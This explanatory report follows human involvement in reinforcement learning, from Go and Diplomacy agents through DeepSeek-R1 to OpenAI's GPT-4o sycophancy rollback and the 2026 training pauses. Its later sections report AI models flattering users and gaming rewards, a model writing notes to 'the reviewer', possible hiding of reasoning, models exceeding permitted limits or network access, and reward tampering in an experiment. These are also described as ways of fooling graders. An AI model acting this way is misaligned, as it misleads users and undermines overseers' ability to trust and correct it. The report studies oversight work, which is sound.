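The human-trained network was better at predicting experts but worse at Go. It was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. Prediction accuracy counts a move as wrong whenever it differs from the expert's, even if it is better, so it is a poor measure of a player that has gone past the experts. (The two networks' ability to predict who won is less clear. The manuscript's text gives the advantage to the human-trained network, but its table shows a larger error for that network, 0.207 compared with 0.177.)

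But the human-trained network only imitated human play, like the drones that received expert advice 100% of the time. It never learned from winning and losing, so its defeat doesn't show that human games are a bad starting point for reinforcement learning.

The best evidence on whether human games hold a program back comes from AlphaGo Master, which used the same network design, search and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, but the larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. This result shows that human games weren't needed. It only suggests that they did harm, because Master also relied on hand-written descriptions of board positions and on quick simulated games, and the AlphaGo Zero paper doesn't report how long Master trained.

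AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human players learn early. Human examples would presumably have taught it ladders sooner, but the delay mattered little because it could train in a perfect simulator.

People still supplied the rules, a scoring method that works for unfinished positions, and the facts that the board is a grid and that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. They also designed the network and the search. Silver and colleagues list the Go-specific items, which makes "without human knowledge" easier to interpret than most such claims. The phrase means that the system used no human games and that no one intervened during the training run.

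### Why self-play can go wrong in Diplomacy

Go is a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, well-designed self-play can approach a strategy that, if the game is balanced, doesn't lose on average against any opponent. That includes human opponents, so the agent doesn't need to know how people play.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. Everyone moves at the same time. In the "no-press" version players can't talk, so they have to signal cooperation through their moves. An army can support another player's attack only if the supporting order exactly matches the attack. If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. For example, three survivors with 14, 10 and 10 centres score 49%, 25% and 25%.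 Seven equally good players average 14.3%.

Suppose two allies can attack from the north or the south, and the attack works only if both choose the same side. Agents that train together might settle on north. They then succeed every time, so their reward would not improve if one of them switched. If human players always attack from the south, these agents fail with every human ally. More self-play won't help, because it includes no examples of what people do.

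*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested self-play in both kinds of game. Its agent, DORA, trained without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA played 26 games against five top players, one of them ranked first, and scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. A program trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of their games, but people didn't find the weaknesses it used, even though they could practise against DORA as much as they liked.

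The seven-player results were very different. SearchBot in this table is an older program that learned from human games.

| One agent | Six opponents | Agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second training run of DORA | 7.5% |
| The second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

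DORA did somewhat worse than an average player among six SearchBots, while a lone SearchBot among six DORAs lost almost completely. The third and fourth rows compare two runs that used the same method and no human data. Each did badly among copies of the other, most likely because each had developed its own conventions. This is evidence against undertraining as the explanation for DORA's result among the SearchBots.

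Starting from human games helped a great deal, but self-play gradually reduced the benefit. The agent in the fifth row, which kept drawing its candidate moves from a network trained on human games, scored 36.3% after 50,000 training updates, 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000. When self-play could change this network too, the score was only 20.5% after 100,000 updates. A designer would have missed the decline by measuring progress only against copies of the agent, or by assuming that starting from human games would keep the agent compatible with people.

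### A dial for human influence

The obvious remedy is to keep human play in view throughout training. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a policy $\tau$ to imitate human games. Their new agent, Diplodocus, then looked for a policy $\pi$ that makes this quantity large:

$$\tilde u(\pi)=u(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\tau)$$

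Here $u$ is the expected score, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from the human-like policy. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much that divergence costs. If the expected score $Q(a)$ of each action is fixed, the best policy is

$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

In words, the agent starts from how often people choose an action and raises or lowers that according to how well the action scores.

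In a hypothetical position, people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, although B has an expected score of 0.30 and A has 0.20.

| $\lambda$ | How often the agent chooses B |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.03 | 76% |
| 0.01 | More than 99.9% |

The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much human behavior influences the agent. At its highest setting the agent only imitates humans, and at zero it only seeks reward. Between these extremes, it can depart from human habits where this gains a lot and keep to them where the choice hardly matters, such as whether to attack from the north or the south. The drone experiment's $\beta$ did something similar with stored expert actions.

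A single value of $\lambda$ was not enough, because the agent has to predict the other players as well as choose its own moves. Diplodocus assumes that players have different values of $\lambda$, from 0.0001 to 0.1. Those with higher values stay closer to typical human play, and those with lower values play more for the best result. In matches it chooses its own moves with $\lambda = 0.0001$, which leaves almost no direct human influence on them, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01 to make its openings more varied and more like human ones. The agent therefore uses the human data mainly to predict what other people will do.

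The comparison agent BRBot shows why the prediction has to be realistic. It learned the best reply to opponents that only imitate human games. Such imitators are usually weaker than the people they copy, so BRBot may have learned to rely on blunders that people seldom make. In games among a mixed group of programs, BRBot scored 18% on average, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, and DORA scored 13%. An agent that started from human games and then trained by self-play, with a fixed human-like network proposing its moves, scored 20%.

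### The tournament with people

Most opponents in these experiments were programs that imitated people, so the researchers also arranged 200 games with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program. The people knew that a program was playing but not which player it was, and they received hourly pay to reduce their incentive to collude. The ranking below covers the 43 participants with at least five games and adjusts for the strength of opponents and for starting positions. The ± figures are standard errors.

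| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The names "High" and "Low" refer to the values of $\lambda$ used in training. Both versions had access to the same human-like policy, and their results were too close to say which setting was better.

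DORA's score was close to the 14.3% that equally good players would average, so it could compete with people. But Diplodocus-High, trained in much the same way with the human-like policy added, scored 14 points more. That gap is nearly three times its standard error, which is good evidence that human data helped. Diplodocus-High led BRBot by only 4 points, less than the standard error of nearly 6. Bakhtin and colleagues also say that the tournament doesn't prove Diplodocus better than the best people. A contractor ended many of the first 80 or so games too early, which may have changed some results, though probably not in favour of any one program.

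Three expert players also studied the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: checked answers and no worked solutions

Solving a maths problem doesn't require coordinating with other players, so language-model reasoning should be closer to Go than to Diplomacy. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested this in two models, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Developers had usually trained a model on human-written solutions before reinforcement learning. For one of the two models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the researchers skipped this step because they suspected human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

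The reward had two parts. One program compared the final answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code against tests. Another checked the format, mainly whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags, but nobody judged the reasoning itself.

For each question the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer's training signal was its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

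Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0, ignoring the format reward. Subtracting the mean (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives each right answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. No one needs to know which step of the reasoning helped, because steps that often lead to right answers become more likely over many questions.

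If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. The method therefore works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. R1-Zero began with a 15.6% success rate on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. If it had that success rate on every training question, about 93% of the groups of 16 would contain at least one right answer. With a success rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one group in 600 would.

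R1-Zero scored that initial 15.6% because it started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a language model that had already learned from a huge amount of human writing. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, but random strings of letters would almost never solve an AIME problem. The robot arms and the agents in 3D worlds needed demonstrations for the same reason. "No human examples" therefore has a narrower meaning for R1-Zero than for AlphaGo Zero. R1-Zero was given no worked solutions at this stage of training, but it had already learned language, and presumably plenty of mathematics, from people.

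Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also began to write much longer reasoning, checking its work and trying other approaches, although this training included no examples of such reasoning. The run used 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in total. At one minute each, marking them by hand would have taken nearly 89,000 hours.

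### What the added examples and preferences changed

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model also did poorly at general tasks such as writing. Guo and colleagues therefore built DeepSeek-R1 in stages. They began with thousands of curated examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with automatic checks. They added a reward based on the share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance on the tasks but made the reasoning easier to read.

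Next, the model wrote many candidate solutions and the researchers kept the best. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the model then trained by imitation on about 800,000 samples, made up of these solutions and examples of other tasks. A final round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

The paper gives scores after each stage. All of the tests below run from 0 to 100.

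| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after curated examples | After checked rewards | After 800,000 samples | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese school maths olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
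| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| General answers, rated by an AI judge (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The drop on AIME from 77.9 to 59.0 doesn't by itself show that human-style examples damage reasoning, because the model in the second column hadn't yet had any of R1's reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero had finished all of its own. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of curated examples. The third column is a fairer comparison, and there R1 was still behind R1-Zero on maths and science but ahead on programming.

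The finished R1 was slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME, much better at programming and following instructions, and clearly worse on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. This gives some support to the idea that human-style reasoning can lower performance, but doesn't prove it, because the two models differed in several ways, including the language reward, which Guo and colleagues know reduces scores. For most users the lower scores were probably worth accepting, since an answer they can't follow is of limited use.

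Most of the final stage's preferences didn't come from people either. For helpfulness, DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times in random order, and the researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. A separate safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. So the large gain on AlpacaEval came from AI feedback, and an AI judge also measured it. The rubric experiments have much the same weakness.

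### An exact test, and the company the agent keeps

To learn without human examples, an agent needs an exact test of success and must not depend on conventions that only people can teach it. These two conditions explain most of the differences between these cases.

| Task | Exact automatic test? | Depends on human conventions? | Result without human examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | No | Stronger than the versions that began with human games |
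| Two-player Diplomacy | Yes | No | Beat top players |
| Seven-player Diplomacy | Yes | Yes | About average among people |
| Maths and programming problems | Yes, for the final answer | Only if someone reads the reasoning | High scores, hard to read |
| Writing and general questions | No | Yes | Poor |

Guo and colleagues are optimistic about the first condition. They expect that machines trained this way could surpass people at any task that a program can check effectively. Seven-player Diplomacy is a case where this needs qualifying. The game's score is exact, and DORA learned to get a high one in games against copies of itself. But that score didn't measure how well it would play with people, because how good a move is depends on who the other players are. To measure that directly, the developers would have needed people in the training games, and self-play requires far more games than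 people could play. Diplodocus solved this problem by using a model of how people play.

R1-Zero's mixing of languages is a milder version of the same problem. Bakhtin and colleagues had used language as their clearest example of a convention that self-play can't discover, because agents that invented their own way of communicating would almost certainly not arrive at English. R1-Zero had already learned English and Chinese, so it didn't have to invent a language. But its reward depended only on the final answer and the format, so reasoning that switched between the two languages earned as much as reasoning in one.

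R1-Zero's training did include a penalty for distance from a reference policy, much like the one in Diplodocus. But every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model, so the penalty slowed each change without holding the model near human writing. In Diplodocus the human-like policy stayed fixed throughout training. A designer who wants lasting human influence has to keep the reference policy fixed as well as choose $\lambda$.

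### Flawed checks, and the human work behind them

An automatic check can miss errors that its tests don't cover. If a programming task asks for a function that sorts lists, and the tests use three known lists, a program can pass by storing the three sorted lists, without sorting anything. Guo and colleagues used rules to check maths and code because they had seen models learn to exploit neural reward models in large training runs. Rules are harder to exploit, but an answer key still rewards lucky guesses and right answers reached by bad reasoning.

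Small flaws in a check matter most on the hardest tasks. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 99% of the accepted answers are right. If it is right once in 200 attempts, only a third of them are. Training then mostly reinforces wrong answers, and the problem grows if the model can repeat what got them accepted.

The last stage of R1's training ran for 1,700 steps, but the researchers used preference rewards, a weaker check, only in the last 400 because longer training with them led to over-optimisation. For tasks without a reliable reward, the researchers had people write or annotate examples and kept reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

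Removing human examples shifted the human work to providing tasks and reliable tests. AlphaGo Zero needed very little of this work, since one set of rules produces an endless supply of new positions and scores them all. R1-Zero couldn't generate its own problems. Each training step used 32 questions, and every question needed a correct answer or a set of tests in advance. Guo and colleagues conclude that progress depends more on hard questions, a reliable check and enough computing power than on large-scale human annotation.

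An exact check also has to be fast. Software engineering has automated tests, but they take so long to run on large projects that the researchers did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks. R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 at those tasks.

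## Language-model training at OpenAI and Anthropic: user ratings in 2025, halted runs in 2026

The automatic checks used to train DeepSeek-R1's reasoning work for maths and code, but not for ordinary conversation, which has no answer key. A company with a popular chatbot can instead use its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to the reward for GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, along with several other changes. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. In 2026 OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic applied human judgment to whole training runs, stopping them to review the tasks and graders before continuing.

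### Thumbs-up as a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model first imitates good answers written by people or other models, then goes through reinforcement learning. The reward combines several signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its written rules, and whether users like them.

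The April update combined better use of user feedback, changes to what ChatGPT remembers about each user, fresher data and other adjustments. It added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

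OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. It adds that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI doesn't publish the weights, but a simplified reward shows how this could work:

$$R=(1-w)\,P+w\,U$$

Here $P$ is an answer's score on the primary signal, $U$ is its score from users, and $w$ is the weight of the user ratings. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

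| Weight of user ratings | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The primary signal penalises flattery equally in every row, but it has less influence as the ratings gain weight. Once $w$ passes 0.5, training favours the flattering answer.

Users also rate a response before some of its important effects appear. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone told that quitting a job on the spot is brave may click thumbs-up today and regret quitting next month. OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, although it is harder to measure.

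User ratings need almost no paid labour, so designers have little financial reason to limit them. But the GPT-4o case suggests that giving them too much weight can do harm. Unlike paid labellers, users rate answers without instructions, and those answers are often about their own ideas.

### How much of the flattery came from the ratings

OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can separate their effects. It initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. The model's memory of a user also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports testing the update without the ratings, or with the ratings as the only change.

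The accounts also differ in emphasis. The shorter one attributes the problem to short-term feedback, while the longer one attributes it to several changes. The shorter one describes user ratings as something OpenAI already used in training, but the longer one says the update introduced an additional signal based on ratings, so it is unclear how much more influence the ratings had in April than before.

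The share due to the ratings may not have a single value. Suppose flattery becomes the better strategy once the changes push towards it by 4 points. If the ratings push by 2 points and two other changes by 1.5 each, the total is 5, and removing any one of the three would have prevented the problem. But each is harmless alone, so a team that tested them separately would have approved them all.

The ratings likely contributed to the problem, but the evidence doesn't show that they were enough to cause it on their own, or that using ratings always has this effect.

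### What the testers noticed

Before launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. The behavioural evaluations generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The A/B test suggested that users liked the model. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the measures it uses in such tests, so it was evaluating the model partly on much the same signal it had used in training. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up clicks will do well on that measure whether or not its advice has improved.

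Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but their testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

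OpenAI doesn't report how often the testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they felt uneasy about half of all updates, their unease about this one was weak evidence, even though the update turned out badly.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early use and internal signals had made the problem clear. To reduce the harm quickly, the company that night changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The correction was quick because OpenAI still had the older model and didn't need to train a new one.

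OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It committed to giving hands-on testing more weight and to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B results look good. These commitments let a few careful judgments overrule many quick ones. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

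### Why a small group of users can be enough

After the GPT-4o update, the model flattered users so widely that OpenAI noticed within days. Training on user ratings could also produce a model that manipulates only the few users who respond to it, which would be much harder to notice.

Suppose 70% of users give honest answers a thumbs-up. Flattery raises that share to 100% among the 2% of users who are easily swayed, but lowers it to 65% among everyone else.

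| Strategy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70.0% |
| Flatter everyone | 65.7% |
| Flatter only the easily swayed 2% | 70.6% |

A model that can't tell its users apart earns the most reward by staying honest. If it can tell from conversations who is easily swayed, it earns the most with the third strategy, flattering only those users. The other 98% of users can't prevent this, because reinforcement learning rewards each answer separately and they never rate the answers written for the 2%. Flattering an easily swayed user gains 30 points, however rare such users are.

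Average approval rises by only 0.6 points, which looks like a small improvement. With 2% of users easily swayed, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of theirs. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI, and 2% of them is 10 million people.

This calculation shows an incentive to flatter certain users, but the model may not learn to do so in training. It would have to try flattery on the right users often enough to learn the pattern, which takes longer when the group is small. A strong primary signal could also cancel the gain. Stored memories might make the pattern easier to learn because they give the model more information about each user.

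### Judging the task instead of the answer

Staff can't read every answer in a large training run, so people increasingly judge the material that produces the rewards. Companies call a task, together with its tools and grader, an *environment*.

| What a person judges | Example | What a wrong judgment affects |
|---|---|---|
| A single output | Rating one answer | One reward |
| A task | Checking that a coding problem has an honest solution | Every attempt at that task |
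| A grader | Checking that its tests reject a fake solution | Every attempt it scores |
| A run | Deciding whether to continue, stop or go back | The whole model |

One decision about a grader can replace thousands of decisions about individual answers, and a mistake in it can affect just as many. The intervention rate doesn't measure this kind of involvement. It is zero even when staff halt a run for a month, because nobody takes over any of the agent's actions.

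### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed odd habits in the model Claude Mythos Preview during its reinforcement learning. It wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task mentioned no reviewer, and added excessive caveats to its answers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned these habits.

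By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. An automated system flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide on each flag. The company had also found that some runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which might teach it to hide what it is really doing. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Each repaired environment had to pass a new review before Anthropic would use it in training again.

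Human reviewers also weakened this system by dismissing some correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training too long. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 environments, 100 are flawed, and the automated system flags 90 of those along with 45 sound ones. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one correct flag in five, 28 flawed environments remain: 10 that the system missed and 18 that reviewers let through. Removing every flagged environment without review would leave only 10 flawed ones but would also discard the 45 sound ones. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

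In July, Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, after discovering that its models had acted outside their permitted limits during security tests. It used the time to build an automated classifier to detect such behaviour during training. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments remained paused until a person could review them, and others until a better classifier was ready.

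### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's agents had also exceeded their limits in July, in an incident that affected the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then decided job by job which could safely resume. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework.

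OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says that this run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

A second halt followed in September, when a research model in training got past the limits on its network access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

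| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to all production environments | About a month from April |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk environments | Several weeks in summer, longer for some |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks in summer |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days from September |

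In their accounts of the summer pauses, both companies present the decisions as the company's own and don't name the people who made them.

The pauses took a lot of work as well as time. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of a wider security effort that began in April, and some researchers left their training work to help. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

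### Who can stop a run now

Under the monitoring rules OpenAI introduced in August, software watches the models and alerts staff when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, training continues if a reviewer dismisses a flag.

OpenAI later built a faster way to act on such decisions. According to IT之家, a central control can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of someone giving the order, without relying on each research job to shut itself down.

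In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a whole run before continuing any reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. Ideally, this document would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, partly because models behave in hard-to-predict ways at each new level of ability.

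*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for checking training data by hand as well as with software, and for adjusting graders to penalise cheating. An alert can also pause a run automatically. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the approval process. Someone other than the author of the safety case writes a dissenting report on its weaknesses, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

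Suppose three reviewers each have a 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one of them vetoes the flawed run is 87.5%. But if each would also wrongly reject a sound run 10% of the time, they would block 27% of sound runs. Because the reviewers read the same safety case, they may all miss the same flaw, just as several AI judges can share a mistake. The dissenting report helps by giving them a second view of the evidence.

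All of these reviewers work for the company that wants to finish the run. To offset this, the guidelines make the senior leader of a run directly responsible for its safety case and count safety in performance reviews. They also give internal oversight bodies access to the safety case and let auditors check it.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

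At the start of December, the companies still decided for themselves when to pause. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it couldn't tell whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic had delayed *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, by six weeks for its new advanced models, a decision it described as independent of any safety incident. OpenAI proposed common standards requiring a company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed level of ability, but it did not specify who would enforce them.

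### Whether the added review changed the models

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments where cheating had earned rewards or could have. In simulations, the trained model was willing to tamper with its own reward and to take harmful actions to complete its tasks. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that flawed environments can cause serious misbehaviour.

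The experiment is weaker evidence for the benefit of human review. Anthropic selected all 80 environments for their flaws, whereas it had flagged a little over a tenth of its normal mix. The experiment doesn't show how much harm that smaller share would do, or how much of that harm reviewers prevent. Anthropic thinks its spring overhaul is a major reason its public models behave better, but it hasn't reported training the same model with and without the overhaul.

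Anthropic later found that its models had become less prone to one of the faults behind the July incidents, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The company suspects that updated training environments caused the improvement. In a separate test, adding environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced the fault, which supports this explanation, but Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause.

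OpenAI's results have a similar gap. In simulated tests that tempted models to break the rules instead of solving a very hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break them 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, including changes in pretraining and more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning. The new guidelines call for this kind of grading work, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect or that of the summer pause.

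The September incident happened about three weeks after the large run restarted, so the summer's extra safeguards hadn't prevented every failure. They may still have made failures rarer or less serious, but a short period without incidents wouldn't prove that. If serious incidents had been happening at random about once every two months, there would be a 37% chance of none in the next two months even if the review had no effect.

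Human decisions changed what happened to particular models. Anthropic discarded three days of training, and OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI says its requirements slow releases but give it more confidence to proceed. Neither company has published a comparison showing how much safer the resulting models are.

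## Factors that call for more or less human involvement

The cases so far involve people at different points, and in many of them the researchers or companies changed several things at once. The table shows what they changed in each case and whether the comparison isolates the effect of human involvement.

| Case | Human input | What changed | Outcome | Does it isolate the human part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
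| Drones | Advice from programs standing in for an expert | Share of advice: 10%, 20% or 100% | Best at 20%, poor at 100% | Only between 10% and 20%, because at 100% the agent also stopped learning from reward |
| Atari | About 4.5 hours of watching every frame, then a learned blocker | Blocking or no blocking | No catastrophes in two games, a fiftieth of the death rate in a third | Yes for person and blocker together, but not for the hours of watching |
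| Robot arms | 20–30 demonstrations and live corrections | No corrections, but 200 demonstrations | Success fell to 48% on one task and 0% on another, and stayed at 100% on a third | Nearly, since the extra demonstrations should have helped |
| Data-centre cooling | Approval of settings, later limits on settings | No approval step | Savings of 40% before and about 30% after, on different measures | No |
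| Comparisons | 700 to 5,500 judgments of short clips | Judgments all at the start, or throughout training | Poor results when all came at the start | Yes for timing, though a program gave the answers |
| AI feedback | Labels for pairs of answers | Labels from people or from a language model | Equal on summaries and helpfulness, AI labels ahead on harmlessness | Yes |
| Go | Human games | No human games | Stronger play | No, because other parts of the program changed too |
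| Seven-player Diplomacy | Human games | A human-like policy added to self-play | Average score of 27% instead of 13% | Nearly |
| Language-model reasoning | Curated examples and preferences | Both added | Easier to read, better at instructions, worse on some maths and science | No |
| GPT-4o | Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | Ratings added to the reward | Flattery | No, because OpenAI made several changes together |
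| Training runs at OpenAI and Anthropic | Staff review of tasks, graders and runs | More review, some runs halted | Better behaviour in some tests | No |

The cleanest comparisons test whether human input is present, where it comes from, or when it arrives, but few vary the amount. To work out which factors call for more or less of it, a designer has to compare different tasks, and controlling a robot arm differs from playing Go in many ways besides how much human help it needs. The factors below are therefore reasons to expect the appropriate amount to differ, but none has a reliable threshold.

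### Whether the reward can be trusted

An exact automatic test removes most of the need for people to judge results. Nobody had to mark the millions of answers in DeepSeek's maths training or score AlphaGo Zero's games. But other kinds of human input may still be necessary. The robot arms had an automatic success test but learned nothing without human data. People had to set limits for the cooling systems, even though the systems could measure energy use. Diplomacy has an exact score, but the agent didn't learn from it how people play.

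Where such a test exists, human time is often better spent checking the test. If a person inspects 300 attempts that passed and finds nothing wrong, probably fewer than 1% of passes are false. (With no errors in $n$ checks, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about $3/n$.) At two minutes per attempt, the inspection takes ten hours, and the result holds for all similar attempts until the agent's behaviour changes.

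A reward that the agent can exploit calls for more human checking, but not always for more human input to the reward. In the rubric experiments, a weak judge's scores kept rising while the answers got worse according to outside judges. With GPT-4o, the exploitable signal was people's ratings, so giving them even more weight would probably have increased the flattery.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, describe an older form of this problem. An agent that treats a trainer's praise as a reward to collect often falls into a *positive reward cycle*. Suppose a trainer gives a robot dog +10 for each step towards a goal and −5 for each step away. The dog gains 5 points each time it steps forwards and back, for as long as the trainer keeps responding, but it stops earning points once it reaches the goal.

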